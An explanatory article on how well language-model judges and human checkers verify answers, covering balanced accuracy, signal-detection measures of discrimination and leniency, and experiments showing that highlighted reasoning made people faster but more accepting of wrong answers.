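# Does highlighted reasoning help a language model judge answers? Evidence markup and the limits of model judges

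## What a model judge does and how its accuracy is measured

A model judge is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that evaluates answers written by a language model. Developers often use judges because models write answers much faster than people can check them. The judge receives a question and an answer, usually with instructions on what to look for, and returns a verdict. Researchers call this arrangement "LLM-as-a-judge". The model that wrote the answer is called the answerer, and a developer can use the same model in both roles.

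Answerers commonly write out the steps that lead to their answer. These steps are called the reasoning, or "chain of thought", and a judge may see all of them or only the final answer. Highlighted reasoning adds tags that link statements in the answer to the facts in the question that support them. These tags might help a judge because an error is often a statement based on no fact or on the wrong one. Measuring whether they help takes some care, because a judge can appear to improve without getting better at spotting errors.

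Judges are now used in most stages of AI development. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists comparing models, filtering synthetic training data and supplying rewards for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and learns from the ones that earn a high reward. A judge can also pick the best of several candidate answers. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, did this on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of tasks that AI agents carry out by typing computer commands. They calculated that a perfect judge choosing from every attempt on the benchmark's leaderboard would reach a success rate of 98.9%. When their own judge chose, the success rate was 86.5%. When they used the same method to supply rewards, it made one small model's training in mathematics about 1.1 times as efficient in its use of samples.

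### Verifying, comparing and scoring

A judge can verify a single answer, compare two answers and name the better one, or score an answer on a scale. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in the survey *LLMs-as-Judges*, warn that developers can't reliably turn scores into comparisons by checking which score is higher. A judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, then prefer the second when it sees them side by side. It may also prefer answer A to B and B to C, but not A to C.

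A judge can give very different results when it scores answers separately than when it compares them directly. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge the same 7,000 pairs of answers both ways. Scoring each answer from 0 to 100 produced ties in 59.8% of the pairs, while direct comparison produced ties in 3.9%. Choosing by score captured 21.1% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones, and choosing by direct comparison captured 61.2%. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reports that four judges barely disagreed when they compared answers but disagreed a good deal when they scored them from 0 to 5. Because of these differences, and because a comparison usually produces a winner even when both answers are wrong, a judge's record at comparing answers is weak evidence of how well it verifies them.

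The case for highlights concerns verification, which means deciding whether a given answer is correct without seeing the correct answer. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) used the plain form of this task in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, giving models of many sizes a problem and a proposed answer. Each model reasoned in writing before answering "correct" or "incorrect".

Judging is a different and probably much easier task when the model is given the correct answer. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten recent models on 600 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The judges averaged 96.5% accuracy, but each had the verified answer and so mostly had to decide whether two answers matched, which a model can do even for a problem it can't solve.

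### Acceptance rates and the base-rate problem

Suppose an answerer gives 1,000 answers, and 900 are correct. A judge that accepts every answer without reading it is 90% accurate but catches none of the 100 errors. This base-rate problem gets worse as answerers improve, because the same judge is 99% accurate when 99% of the answers are correct.

The remedy is to measure the judge separately on correct and wrong answers. Its true acceptance rate is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. A perfect judge would have rates of 100% and 0%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's accuracy on correct answers (the true acceptance rate) and its accuracy on wrong answers (100% minus the false acceptance rate). A judge that accepts everything has a balanced accuracy of (100% + 0%) / 2, or 50%, the same as a coin toss.

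Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give a case in which choosing by plain accuracy leads to the wrong judge. Two judges looked for safety violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which contained one. The first judge was 90% accurate and the second 85%, but the first missed 36 violations and the second only 20. The second judge has the higher balanced accuracy, at 81% against 75%. Collot and colleagues then simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy identified the best judge for ranking models in 75.2% of the simulations, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy.

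An imperfect judge understates the difference in accuracy between two answerers. The real difference is multiplied by a factor equal to the judge's true acceptance rate minus its false acceptance rate. If those rates are 84% and 16%, the factor is 0.68, so two answerers that are really 10 points apart appear only 6.8 points apart. Balanced accuracy rises and falls with this factor, whatever the mix of correct and wrong answers in the test.

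A single acceptance rate can mislead as badly as plain accuracy. *VerifierBench* (2026) covers a related task, in which models write programs that check the work of AI agents. On one group of tasks, the programs written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accepted none of the adversarial wrong solutions, but only 23.0% of the valid ones.

### Discrimination and leniency

Balanced accuracy corrects for the base rate, but a judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones must still be separated from its readiness to call an answer right. Psychologists have faced the same problem in studying memory. Hypnosis sometimes helps people recall more of what they have learned, but it also leads them to "recall" more things that never happened. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) point out in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that hypnosis may have improved these people's memory, or may only have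 made them more willing to report memories they were unsure about. Signal detection theory is a statistical method for distinguishing between these explanations.

Applied to a judge, the theory assumes that each answer provides some amount of evidence that it is correct, and that the judge accepts the answer when this evidence passes a threshold. Correct answers provide more evidence on average, but the two groups overlap, since some wrong answers look very good. Picture the groups as two bell curves on one line. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves. Leniency depends on where the threshold sits, which the criterion c measures. A judge with a lower threshold accepts more of the correct answers and more of the wrong ones too. Both quantities follow from the two acceptance rates:

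d′ = z(true acceptance rate) − z(false acceptance rate)

c = −½ [z(true acceptance rate) + z(false acceptance rate)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. That position is the point with the given share of the area under the curve to its left, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Half of the area lies to the left of the centre, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the centre, and about 16% to the left of the point one standard deviation below it, so z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the judge does not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, and a higher d′ means that it distinguishes them better. A c of 0 means that the judge is not biased towards either verdict, and a negative c means that it is biased towards accepting answers.

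A neutral judge that accepts 84% of correct answers and 16% of wrong ones has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2 and a c of 0. A lenient judge accepts 93% of correct answers and 31% of wrong ones. Since z(93%) is about 1.5 and z(31%) is about −0.5, its d′ is also about 2, but its c is about −0.5. The lenient judge rejects fewer wrong answers and fewer correct ones, but it distinguishes between them equally well. The table gives the usual measures for these two judges and for the judge that accepts everything.

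| | Neutral judge | Lenient judge | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| True acceptance rate | 84% | 93% | 100% |
| False acceptance rate | 16% | 31% | 100% |
| d′ | 1.99 | 1.97 | undefined |
| c | 0.00 | −0.49 | undefined |
| Balanced accuracy | 84% | 81% | 50% |
| Plain accuracy, 900 of 1,000 answers correct | 84.0% | 90.6% | 90.0% |
| Plain accuracy, 100 of 1,000 answers correct | 84.0% | 71.4% | 10.0% |

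Plain accuracy favours the lenient judge when most answers are correct and the neutral judge when most are wrong. Balanced accuracy still puts the two judges three points apart, although they discriminate between correct and wrong answers practically equally well. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is balanced accuracy on another scale, depends on both the ability to discriminate and the readiness to say yes. A gain of a few points in balanced accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a judge has become better at recognising errors. This does not refute Collot and colleagues, who want to know which judge, as it stands, to use for comparing models.

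Leniency still has practical consequences. If only 100 of 1,000 answers are correct, 37% of the answers the neutral judge accepts are correct, compared with 25% for the lenient judge. The best threshold depends on which mistake is worse. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) covers scientific problems where human experts examine every solution the judge accepts. It aims to reject as many wrong solutions as possible while keeping the loss of valid ones below a set limit.

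There is good evidence that leniency shifts easily in real models. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment, a more detailed prompt barely changed accuracy, but the share of the judges' errors that were false acceptances fell from 81.3% to 52.4%. They call this share "leniency", but it differs from c because it also depends on how many of the answers are wrong. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small judges, found that telling one model to be lenient led it to accept wrong solutions with plausible reasoning, while telling another to be strict led it to reject correct ones. Performance dropped by 10.2% and 11.9%, respectively.

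The clearest demonstration involves a different yes-or-no decision, whether an AI agent should act. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two models with balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64 on a test of when to call a software tool. One rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it on most examples, whether or not it was needed. In further experiments, Dong and colleagues trained models to act more readily, with no significant change in discrimination. Accuracy rose for models that had been too cautious and fell for models that had been too ready to act. Anyone who looked only at a cautious model's accuracy would have concluded that it had learned something about when to act.

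d′ is independent of leniency only if both groups of evidence follow bell curves of equal width, and Stanislaw and Todorov note that yes-or-no verdicts cannot be used to test this assumption. Testing it requires graded verdicts, such as ratings of how sure the judge is. The formulas for d′ and c also fail when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to each count of accepted answers and 1 to each total number of answers. Values of c from different benchmarks are hard to compare because they depend on the examples in each. c also doesn't explain why a model leans one way. Dong and colleagues reversed the wording of their questions, so that "No" meant "act", and found that in four of 16 models most of the apparent caution was a preference for the word "No".

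An intervention can also change both the threshold and discrimination at once. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested whether changing a model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, acts as a shift in the threshold. Over 168,000 trials with three models, higher temperature both shifted the threshold and raised discrimination.

Highlights could raise a judge's discrimination, its leniency, or both. Tags that point to the supporting facts might expose a statement that has no support, or they might make every answer look better supported, including the wrong ones. If highlights turned the neutral judge in the table into the lenient one, and 900 of 1,000 answers were correct, its accuracy would rise by 6.6 points. Most people would take that for a success, but the judge would also accept nearly twice as many wrong answers.

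## How highlights are added to reasoning and what they do for a model that reads them

Highlighted reasoning comes from Highlighted Chain of Thought (HoT), a prompting method introduced in *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025). The method is meant to address a common failure, in which a model overlooks or misstates a fact given in the question. The model first copies out the question and puts tags around the key facts. It then writes its answer, with matching tags wherever it uses one of those facts. The tags should steer the model towards the facts as it writes and let a reader trace each statement back to the question.

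### Writing the tags

Good tags are hard to get just by asking for them, partly because different kinds of question need different highlights. The prompt therefore includes eight worked examples, each with a question, the same question with tags, and a tagged answer. The new question follows, with an instruction to tag the phrases that matter most for answering it and then write an answer that refers back to them.

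To produce the worked examples, Nguyen and colleagues first tagged 15 questions and answers by hand. They tagged a phrase in the question as a key fact if nobody could answer the question without it, then tagged the phrases in the answer that referred to the same things. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, used these 15 as a guide. For each dataset, it wrote ordinary step-by-step answers to eight randomly chosen questions, tagged the questions, and tagged the answers to match.

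Here is an invented question as a model might rewrite it:

```
A bakery that opened in 1987 sells rolls in
<fact1>bags of 6</fact1>. Mara buys <fact2>4 bags</fact2>
and gives <fact3>5 rolls</fact3> to a neighbour.
How many rolls does she have left?
```

The tagged answer would look like this:

```
Mara buys <fact2>4 bags</fact2> of <fact1>6 rolls</fact1>,
which makes 24 rolls. She gives away <fact3>5 rolls</fact3>,
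so she has 24 - 5 = 19 rolls left.
```

The year has no tag because the number of rolls doesn't depend on it. The numbers 24 and 19 have none because they are results of the calculation and correspond to nothing in the question. A model can read the tags as text, and a few lines of code can turn each numbered tag into a colour so that a person sees "bags of 6" and "6 rolls" in the same shade.

Copying the question makes the output longer. On five datasets with long questions, the rewritten question took up 62% of the model's output on average.

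### What tagging does for the answerer

Nguyen and colleagues compared HoT with an ordinary prompt that contained the same eight questions and answers without tags. They used 22 datasets and up to five models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. All five models date from 2024, and models have improved a great deal since.

The average gain was 2.6 percentage points in arithmetic, 2.6 in question answering and reading comprehension, 2.5 in logical reasoning, and 2.0 on a group of harder and mostly longer tasks. These averages combine many small changes with a few large ones. GPT-4o gained 15.5 points on a test of causal judgement, while its changes on the other four logic datasets ranged from −0.8 to +1.2 points. Llama 3.1 70B lost 3.9 points on AQUA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems.

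The gain was much larger on familiar puzzles and maths problems with an altered or added condition. One puzzle is to find the heavier coin among 12, but it includes the detail that all the coins are identical. With the ordinary prompt, a model began the standard procedure of weighing the coins in groups. With HoT, it answered that none was heavier. Nguyen and colleagues report an average gain of 11.4 points on these problems, but this includes an averaging error. Gemini 1.5 Pro's three scores with the ordinary prompt average 50.0%, not the 40.5% given in the paper. Correcting this reduces the average gain to about 9.0 points.

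That is still a large effect, although the datasets seem to be small. The reported percentages fit sets of 80, 34 and 50 questions. If so, a gain of 8.8 points on the 34-question set is three more correct answers. Some of the questions are also odd. One asks for the maximum value of an expression in four positive numbers, then contradicts itself by setting three of them to zero. HoT led Gemini 1.5 Flash to follow this added condition and give the expected answer, 0. A model can do well on such questions by taking the wording literally, which isn't quite the same as reasoning better.

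HoT also made answers more consistent. Nguyen and colleagues measured this with SelfCheckGPT, which compares each sentence of an answer with several other answers from the same model and treats disagreement as a sign of invented facts. Gemini 1.5 Flash's average score fell from 21.2 to 14.9, where lower is better. On a logic task about the order of seven objects, the score fell by more than half, but accuracy rose by only 4.4 points. SelfCheckGPT doesn't check whether answers are correct, so a model that misreads a question the same way every time would still get a very good score.

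Smaller models had trouble with the format. When prompted to use HoT, Llama 3.1 8B did slightly worse on average across 13 datasets. It often tagged its own calculated results, and on one dataset it copied worked examples into 16% of its answers. Training on tagged answers did help Llama 3.2 1B. After training on 3,187 of them, written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, its average on five unfamiliar tests rose from 15.1% to 27.0%. Training on the same number of untagged answers raised it to only 19.2%.

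### Repetition, tags and attention

HoT has the model both repeat the question and tag it. Nguyen and colleagues separated these changes in an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see which ones matter. The results below are their scores averaged over the four models and six datasets they used.

| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary worked examples | 81.5% |
| Question repeated, no tags | 83.2% |
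| Question repeated, tags in the question only | 83.2% |
| Question repeated, tags in the answer only | 83.3% |
| Question repeated, tags in both (HoT) | 85.6% |

The averages don't really support Nguyen and colleagues' conclusion that each component improves accuracy independently. Repeating the question added 1.7 points, and tagging only the question or only the answer added at most 0.1 more. Tagging both added 2.4 points over repetition alone, which suggests that the links between question and answer matter more than the tags themselves.

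Even this result depends heavily on AQUA, which accounts for over two-fifths of the 2.4 points. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 83.0% on AQUA with the ordinary prompt, 70.0% when it repeated the question and 89.5% with full HoT. Much of its apparent gain from tags therefore made up for the loss that came with repetition. The answer-only condition is also an imperfect comparison, because Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B still put two or three tags in each question on average.

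The tags had a smaller advantage in a broader comparison. Over five runs on 17 datasets, two Gemini models averaged 85.4% with the ordinary prompt, 85.9% when they repeated the question and 87.2% with HoT. The 1.3-point difference between repetition and HoT is about the size of the variation between runs.

Nguyen and colleagues also moved the tags in the worked answers to random phrases. Accuracy fell by 2.1 points compared with normal HoT, but stayed 1.2 points above the ordinary prompt. The drop was 9.9 points on AQUA and only 0.5 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The models may have left out tags on AQUA after seeing the randomly tagged examples, and elsewhere they could still tag new questions sensibly. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of bad examples than about the effect of reading bad tags.

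Nguyen and colleagues offer attention as an explanation for the gains. Attention is a set of numerical weights that determine how much a language model draws on each earlier token (a word or part of a word) as it processes text. The researchers measured these weights in the final layer of the two large Llama models. Without tags, the key facts received 2.8% of the attention on average. With HoT, the facts and their tags together received 6.9%, but the facts alone received 2.3%, less than without tags.

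This could still improve accuracy. A tag's internal representation might come to carry information about the words inside it, so a model that attends to the tag would be using those words indirectly. But the measurements show only how much attention the tags received, and they might receive a lot of it for other reasons. *Look Twice* (Morini, Sarto and colleagues, 2026) describes "attention sinks", tokens such as punctuation marks that attract a large share of attention whether or not they carry useful information.

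A model can also attend to the right fact and still answer incorrectly. In *SelfElicit*, Liu, Amjad and colleagues (2025) examined several families of models as they answered questions about a passage. In the deeper layers, the sentences containing the evidence received far more attention than the others, even when the model's answer was wrong. Showing that attention explains HoT's gains would require changing the attention weights without changing the text, then checking whether accuracy changed.

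### Highlighting evidence in a source text

Liu and colleagues used their finding to build a system, also called SelfElicit, that highlights evidence automatically. The model reads a question and a passage and generates a single token. The system calculates how much attention each sentence received across the second half of the model's layers. It puts "important" markers around the highest-scoring sentence and every other sentence with at least half that score. The model then reads the marked passage, along with a note explaining the markers, and answers the question.

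They tested six openly available models on four datasets. On HotpotQA, whose questions often require combining facts from different places, Llama 3.1 8B's exact-match score (how often its answer matches the reference answer) rose from 58.9% to 68.5%. The 70-billion-parameter version rose from 71.8% to 75.9%. Marking the entire passage as important raised the smaller model's score only to 60.7%, so most of its gain came from selecting the right sentences.

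SelfElicit did not always help. Mistral 7B's exact-match score on questions about news articles fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.6%. In another test, Liu and colleagues added irrelevant text that made the HotpotQA passages about 15 times as long. SelfElicit usually marked less than a tenth of the longer text, and the model still did better with the marking than without it. But it did clearly worse than on the short passages, so marking the evidence only partly offset the effect of the added text.

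The highlights can also come from a separate model. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Highlighting for Frozen LLMs*, trained a small model to mark passages for a larger one, which they left unchanged. Their system, HiLight, needs no examples of correct highlights. During training, the small model tries four sets of marks on each passage and learns from the ones that lead the larger model to better answers. For question answering, it can mark at most 15% of the text, so it can't succeed by marking everything.

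With Qwen3-14B as the larger model, exact match rose from 55.6% to 60.6% on HotpotQA and from 58.6% to 66.1% on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. Li and colleagues' largest headline gain, 27.5%, is relative and comes from a task in which the model uses a customer's past reviews to predict the next purchase. The correct product appeared in the top ten 2.26% of the time without highlights and 2.88% with them.

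Li and colleagues found that random highlights on HotpotQA reduced exact match to 52.1%, 3.5 points worse than no highlights. Deleting everything except the selected text was almost as bad, at 52.5%, probably because the model needs the surrounding sentences to connect one fact to another. With highlights from GPT-5 mini, which had no special training for the task, Qwen3-14B reached 61.2%, slightly above HiLight, so a capable model can evidently pick out useful evidence for another.

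Highlighting seems harder for a model to do for itself. On the shopping task, Li and colleagues asked five models to highlight their own input before answering. The models' success rates rose by 3% to 8% in relative terms, compared with 9% to 19% when HiLight supplied the highlights. This is only one task, and HiLight was trained on it, so the difference doesn't come purely from who chose the highlights.

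The gains are also smaller for stronger answering models. GPT-5 mini's exact match on HotpotQA rose only from 64.6% to 65.7% with HiLight's highlights. Within the model families that Li and colleagues tested through paid online services, stronger models gained less. Longer passages reduced the benefit too. Qwen3-14B gained 2.0 points instead of 5.0 when distracting documents brought the text to about 32,000 tokens.

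In a sample of 1,000 HotpotQA questions, HiLight corrected 63 wrong answers and made 20 correct answers wrong. Li and colleagues attribute 16.5% of failures to highlights on text that didn't decide the answer, and 33.8% to cases where the highlighter found relevant evidence but the larger model still reasoned badly. It is unclear which set of failures these percentages describe, since neither works out to a whole number of the 20 spoiled answers. Both problems could affect any reader of highlights, including a judge.

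Look Twice applies a similar approach to questions about pictures that require outside knowledge, such as facts from an encyclopedia. The model again generates one token, and the system uses its attention to find the relevant part of the image and the relevant sentences in the retrieved documents. It filters out attention sinks in the image, marks the selected material and discards text it classifies as irrelevant. Morini and colleagues tested ten models on four benchmarks and found average gains of 3.1 to 12.5 points. The system both highlights and deletes, so these figures don't show how much of the gain comes from highlighting. No such system can highlight a fact that is missing from the documents it receives.

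### When the answerer highlights its own answer

These systems show that highlights can help a model that has to find evidence in a lot of distracting text. A judge reading highlighted reasoning may not get the same benefit. SelfElicit, HiLight and Look Twice select evidence before the final answer exists, whereas with HoT the answerer selects it while producing the answer that the judge has to check. If the answerer has misread the question, its highlights may contain the same mistake.

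Suppose the answerer in the bakery example had overlooked the neighbour. It would have tagged "bags of 6" and "4 bags", multiplied them and answered 24. Each tag would correctly link to a fact in the question. The only sign of the error would be an untagged phrase, which the judge would have to find by reading the question carefully, as it would without highlights.

Nguyen and colleagues give a real example of this. A passage about an American football game describes two field goals in the fourth quarter, then a third that ended the game. The answerer did not highlight the third and answered two instead of three.

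The error in another of their examples is harder to spot. A passage says that 1,003 Korean immigrants travelled to Mexico, including 802 men and 231 women and children, and the question asks how many more men there were. Llama 3.1 70B changed 231 to 201 when it copied the question, so it answered 601 instead of the expected 571. Unlike the original numbers, the altered ones add up to 1,003, so a judge that saw only the rewritten question would find the numbers consistent and the answer correct. A judge therefore needs at least the original question as well as the tagged copy.

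Highlights may also help less with the judge's task. In a purchase history or a set of retrieved documents, one useful sentence can be buried among hundreds, while a school maths problem is often only a few sentences long. A judge can easily read all of it, and the error may be in a calculation, which HoT doesn't tag. This may partly explain why Nguyen and colleagues found no consistent improvement when they gave tagged answers to model judges.

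HiLight's training also favoured highlights that improved another model's answers. HoT's tags have not been selected in this way for helping judges. The answerer adds them by following worked examples that show which facts it needs to solve a problem, and these may not be the facts that would help someone else find a mistake. A separate highlighter that learns from whether the judge's verdicts are correct would be closer to HiLight.

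The answerer's own tags could plausibly expose one kind of error. If the model tags a fact in the question but never uses that tag in the answer, a judge could treat the unused tag as a warning, and a simple program could find it. This would catch some answers in which the model identified a fact and then failed to use it. It would miss the football error, where the model never tagged the deciding fact.

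## The same answers checked with and without highlights, by people and by model judges

In two experiments, one with people and one with model judges, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether highlights make errors easier or harder to catch. In both, they took answers written with HoT and made a second copy of each with the tags removed. The two copies had the same wording and the same errors, so comparing them separates the effect of reading the highlights from any effect the highlights had on the answerer.

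### How highlights changed people's verdicts

Nguyen and colleagues recruited 63 people and asked each to check ten answers. The answers came from GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems with the numbers changed, and DROP, whose questions about a passage often require counting or subtraction. For each dataset, the researchers chose 30 correct answers and 30 wrong ones. They randomly assigned each person to see only highlighted answers or only plain ones. Everyone first saw an example and two very easy practice questions in their assigned format. They then had up to two minutes per answer, with no paper, calculator or internet.

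People who saw highlights were about a quarter faster and accepted more answers of both kinds. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the two acceptance rates.

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 62.4 seconds | 47.3 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 72.2% | 54.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 75.5% | 69.7% |
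| d′ | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| c | −0.11 | −0.45 |

The largest change is in leniency. People leaned only slightly towards accepting answers when there were no highlights, but with highlights they were almost as lenient as the lenient judge in the earlier example and accepted 45% of the wrong answers, up from 28%.

Leniency doesn't explain the whole result, because d′ fell too. If the people without highlights had become as lenient as those with them, with a d′ of 1.39 and a c of −0.45, they would have accepted about 87% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The people with highlights did worse on both, accepting 84% of the correct answers and 45% of the wrong ones. If these averages are right, telling people to be more lenient would have worked better than showing them highlights.

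These averages are uncertain, because Nguyen and colleagues report spreads of 20 to 30 points around them. If the spreads are standard deviations across people, and the two groups were about the same size, the 95% margins are roughly ±13 points for the difference on wrong answers, ±12 for the difference on correct answers, and ±9 for the difference in balanced accuracy. The 17.4-point fall on wrong answers is outside its margin. The 5.7-point rise on correct answers is well within its margin, and the 5.9-point fall in balanced accuracy is also within its own. The results are therefore fairly good evidence that highlights led people to miss more errors, but much weaker evidence that highlights helped people recognise correct answers or made them worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

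The scoring may have exaggerated the change in leniency. When someone ran out of time, Nguyen and colleagues recorded a rejection, reasoning that a person who couldn't verify an answer in two minutes probably lacked confidence in it. People without highlights worked more slowly and so probably ran out of time more often. Each timeout on a wrong answer would have counted as a correct judgment, even if the person had found no error. The size of this effect depends on how often people ran out of time and on which answers.

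### The break-even point for people

In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, where half the answers were wrong, users' accuracy went down with highlights. They still list better user accuracy among their main findings, based on an estimate for a more realistic mix in which most answers are correct.

Highlights gained 5.66 points on correct answers and lost 17.38 on wrong ones. If *p* is the share of answers that are correct, the gain and the loss balance when

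*p* × 5.66 = (1 − *p*) × 17.38

which gives a *p* of about 75%. Highlights raise a person's overall accuracy only if the answerer is right more often than that. This threshold is itself very uncertain, since it depends on the small gain on correct answers. If the true gain is zero, highlights never raise accuracy at all.

Suppose people check 1,000 answers, of which 900 are correct. At the measured rates, highlights would raise their accuracy from 78.2% to 81.5%. They would reject about 51 fewer correct answers but accept about 17 more wrong ones. Highlights would therefore reduce total harm only if accepting a wrong answer does less than about three times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. In medicine or law, an undetected error could easily do more harm than that.

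Nguyen and colleagues estimated an average gain of 3.3 points by combining the rates from the experiment with the accuracy of five answerers on 17 datasets. But they used the answerers' accuracy with HoT for the highlighted condition and their accuracy with ordinary prompts for the plain one. Because people make fewer mistakes when checking correct answers than wrong ones, the estimated gain includes an improvement that came from the answerers rather than from the people checking.

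The difference matters most where HoT helped the answerer a lot. For Gemini 1.5 Flash on AQUA, the algebra dataset, the estimated accuracy of people rises from 77.6% to 83.3%. The formula implies that the answerer's accuracy rose from about 81% to 96%. If it had stayed at 81%, the estimate for people would have risen only to 78.9%. Across all datasets, keeping the answerers' accuracy at its ordinary level reduces the average gain from 3.3 points to about 2.7.

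The detailed figures show one clear exception to the estimated improvement, which an earlier version of the paper described as applying to all 17 datasets. On SpartQA, a test of reasoning about where objects are, the estimate falls for all five answerers, by 2.2 points on average. Their accuracy on this test with HoT was only about 59% to 72%, below the break-even point. The estimate also falls for two of the five on a test of causal judgement.

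All these figures assume that people would behave on every dataset as they did on the two tested, and that they would stay equally alert if errors became rare. Someone who has just checked 20 correct answers in a row may well look less carefully at the next one. The experiment could not measure this effect because half its answers were wrong.

### Which errors people accepted

People shown highlights accepted some wrong answers, including the football answer described earlier, in which the answerer neither highlighted nor counted the third field goal. For another football question, the answerer had to add up the lengths of all rushing touchdowns. It highlighted two one-yard runs, missed a 20-yard run by the opposing quarterback, and answered 2 instead of 22. In both cases, the highlights drew attention to the facts the answerer had used and away from the one it had missed.

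Other accepted errors had little to do with which facts had tags. In one problem, a man has 90 toward a music festival that costs 420, and a youth club will pay a fifth of the cost, or 84. The answerer had to find how much more he needs. It highlighted the right facts and calculated the club's share but didn't subtract it, giving 330 instead of 246. In another answer, it multiplied 17 by 241 and got 4,100 instead of 4,097. Highlights can't expose that mistake, and a person without paper or a calculator might reasonably let it pass.

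A passage about an uprising in Bavaria shows a different kind of error. The question asks how many regions the uprising *started* in, and the correct answer is three, but the answerer also counted three places to which it later spread. The passage mentions all of these places, so highlighting them makes the answer easy to trace to the text but doesn't show that it answers a different question.

These examples suggest why someone might become both faster and more lenient. Matching colours let a person quickly confirm that a number or name in the answer appears in the question, but that check misses many errors. If people relied on it instead of working through the problem, they would save time and miss those errors. The experiment didn't record how people reached their verdicts, so this is only a plausible explanation.

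### Other displays for people

More elaborate displays have produced better results, though this evidence has problems too. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 125 undergraduates to check school maths solutions in one of four formats. One was plain text. The closest to HoT showed the solution one step at a time beside a summary of the problem, with each quantity in its own colour. The other two presented the reasoning as lines of simple code or as a diagram. Average accuracy was 73.5% with plain text, 80.6% with coloured steps, 82.5% with code and 85.6% with the diagram.

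Each student saw nine wrong solutions and one correct one. A student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, higher than the average for any format. Accuracy alone therefore can't rule out that the new displays raised scores by making students more suspicious.

A second measure, whether students who rejected a solution could identify the faulty step, is more convincing. They identified it correctly 66.1% of the time with plain text, 79.3% with coloured steps and 85.2% with the diagram. The solutions had four to seven steps, so students who only suspected an error and guessed where it was would have scored much lower. But the coloured display also changed the layout and pacing, so the gain can't be attributed to colour. Zhou and colleagues also report the same test statistic for accuracy, error location and response time, which is almost certainly a mistake for at least two of them.

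People's preferences are a poor guide to which display works. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested 50 people on GPT-5's reasoning, shown in six formats and with errors added to some of it. They most often preferred Plan-and-Solve, which states a plan and then carries it out. With this format, people saw errors in 19.2% of the correct reasoning and located 57.1% of the real errors, compared with 7.7% and 95.5% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The percentages are consistent with very small samples, such as five false alarms in 26 cases against two in 26, so the difference in locating errors is more reliable than the difference in false alarms.

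In HoT, the colours mark facts that the answerer used, but a display can instead mark steps that may be wrong. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes ReasonDiag, a system that checks factual statements against web searches and uses a logic program to test whether each step follows from earlier ones. It also flags a statement if the search finds nothing or the sources conflict. This produces some false alarms, but it gives people a reason to look more closely. Interviews with 16 users found that the system helped people identify faulty steps, but interviews can't establish whether people also became too trusting of unflagged steps.

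### The test with model judges

Nguyen and colleagues gave the same task to six model judges. They collected 500 highlighted answers from GSM-Symbolic and DROP, half of them correct, with 100 from each of five answerers. The plain versions were again the same answers with the tags removed. The researchers prompted each judge to decide whether the answer was correct or flawed and, "after thinking and solving", to answer yes or no.

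Each judge received the answers as text, with the tags visible as code. Five also received them as screenshots, with the tags shown as colours, as they were for people. DeepSeek R1 received only text because it can't process images. The results below are for text, and the first value in each pair is without highlights.

| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Balanced accuracy | Change in balanced accuracy (points) | Change in d′ | Change in c |
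|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63.9% → 53.4% | 64.4% → 66.9% | 64.1% → 60.2% | −4.0 | −0.20 | +0.17 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 63.6% → 61.6% | 63.6% → 68.0% | 63.6% → 64.8% | +1.2 | +0.07 | +0.09 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83.6% → 87.6% | 52.4% → 47.2% | 68.0% → 67.4% | −0.6 | +0.05 | −0.15 |
| GPT-4o | 95.2% → 96.0% | 43.2% → 36.0% | 69.2% → 66.0% | −3.2 | −0.10 | −0.14 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 90.0% → 90.8% | 44.0% → 42.4% | 67.0% → 66.6% | −0.4 | +0.01 | −0.04 |
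| Llama 3.2 90B | 88.8% → 89.6% | 47.2% → 59.6% | 68.0% → 74.6% | +6.6 | +0.36 | +0.14 |

Balanced accuracy rose for two judges and fell for four, with an average change of −0.1 points. The average change in d′ was +0.03, which is also negligible. GPT-4o mini's balanced accuracy fell slightly while its d′ rose, because it also became more lenient.

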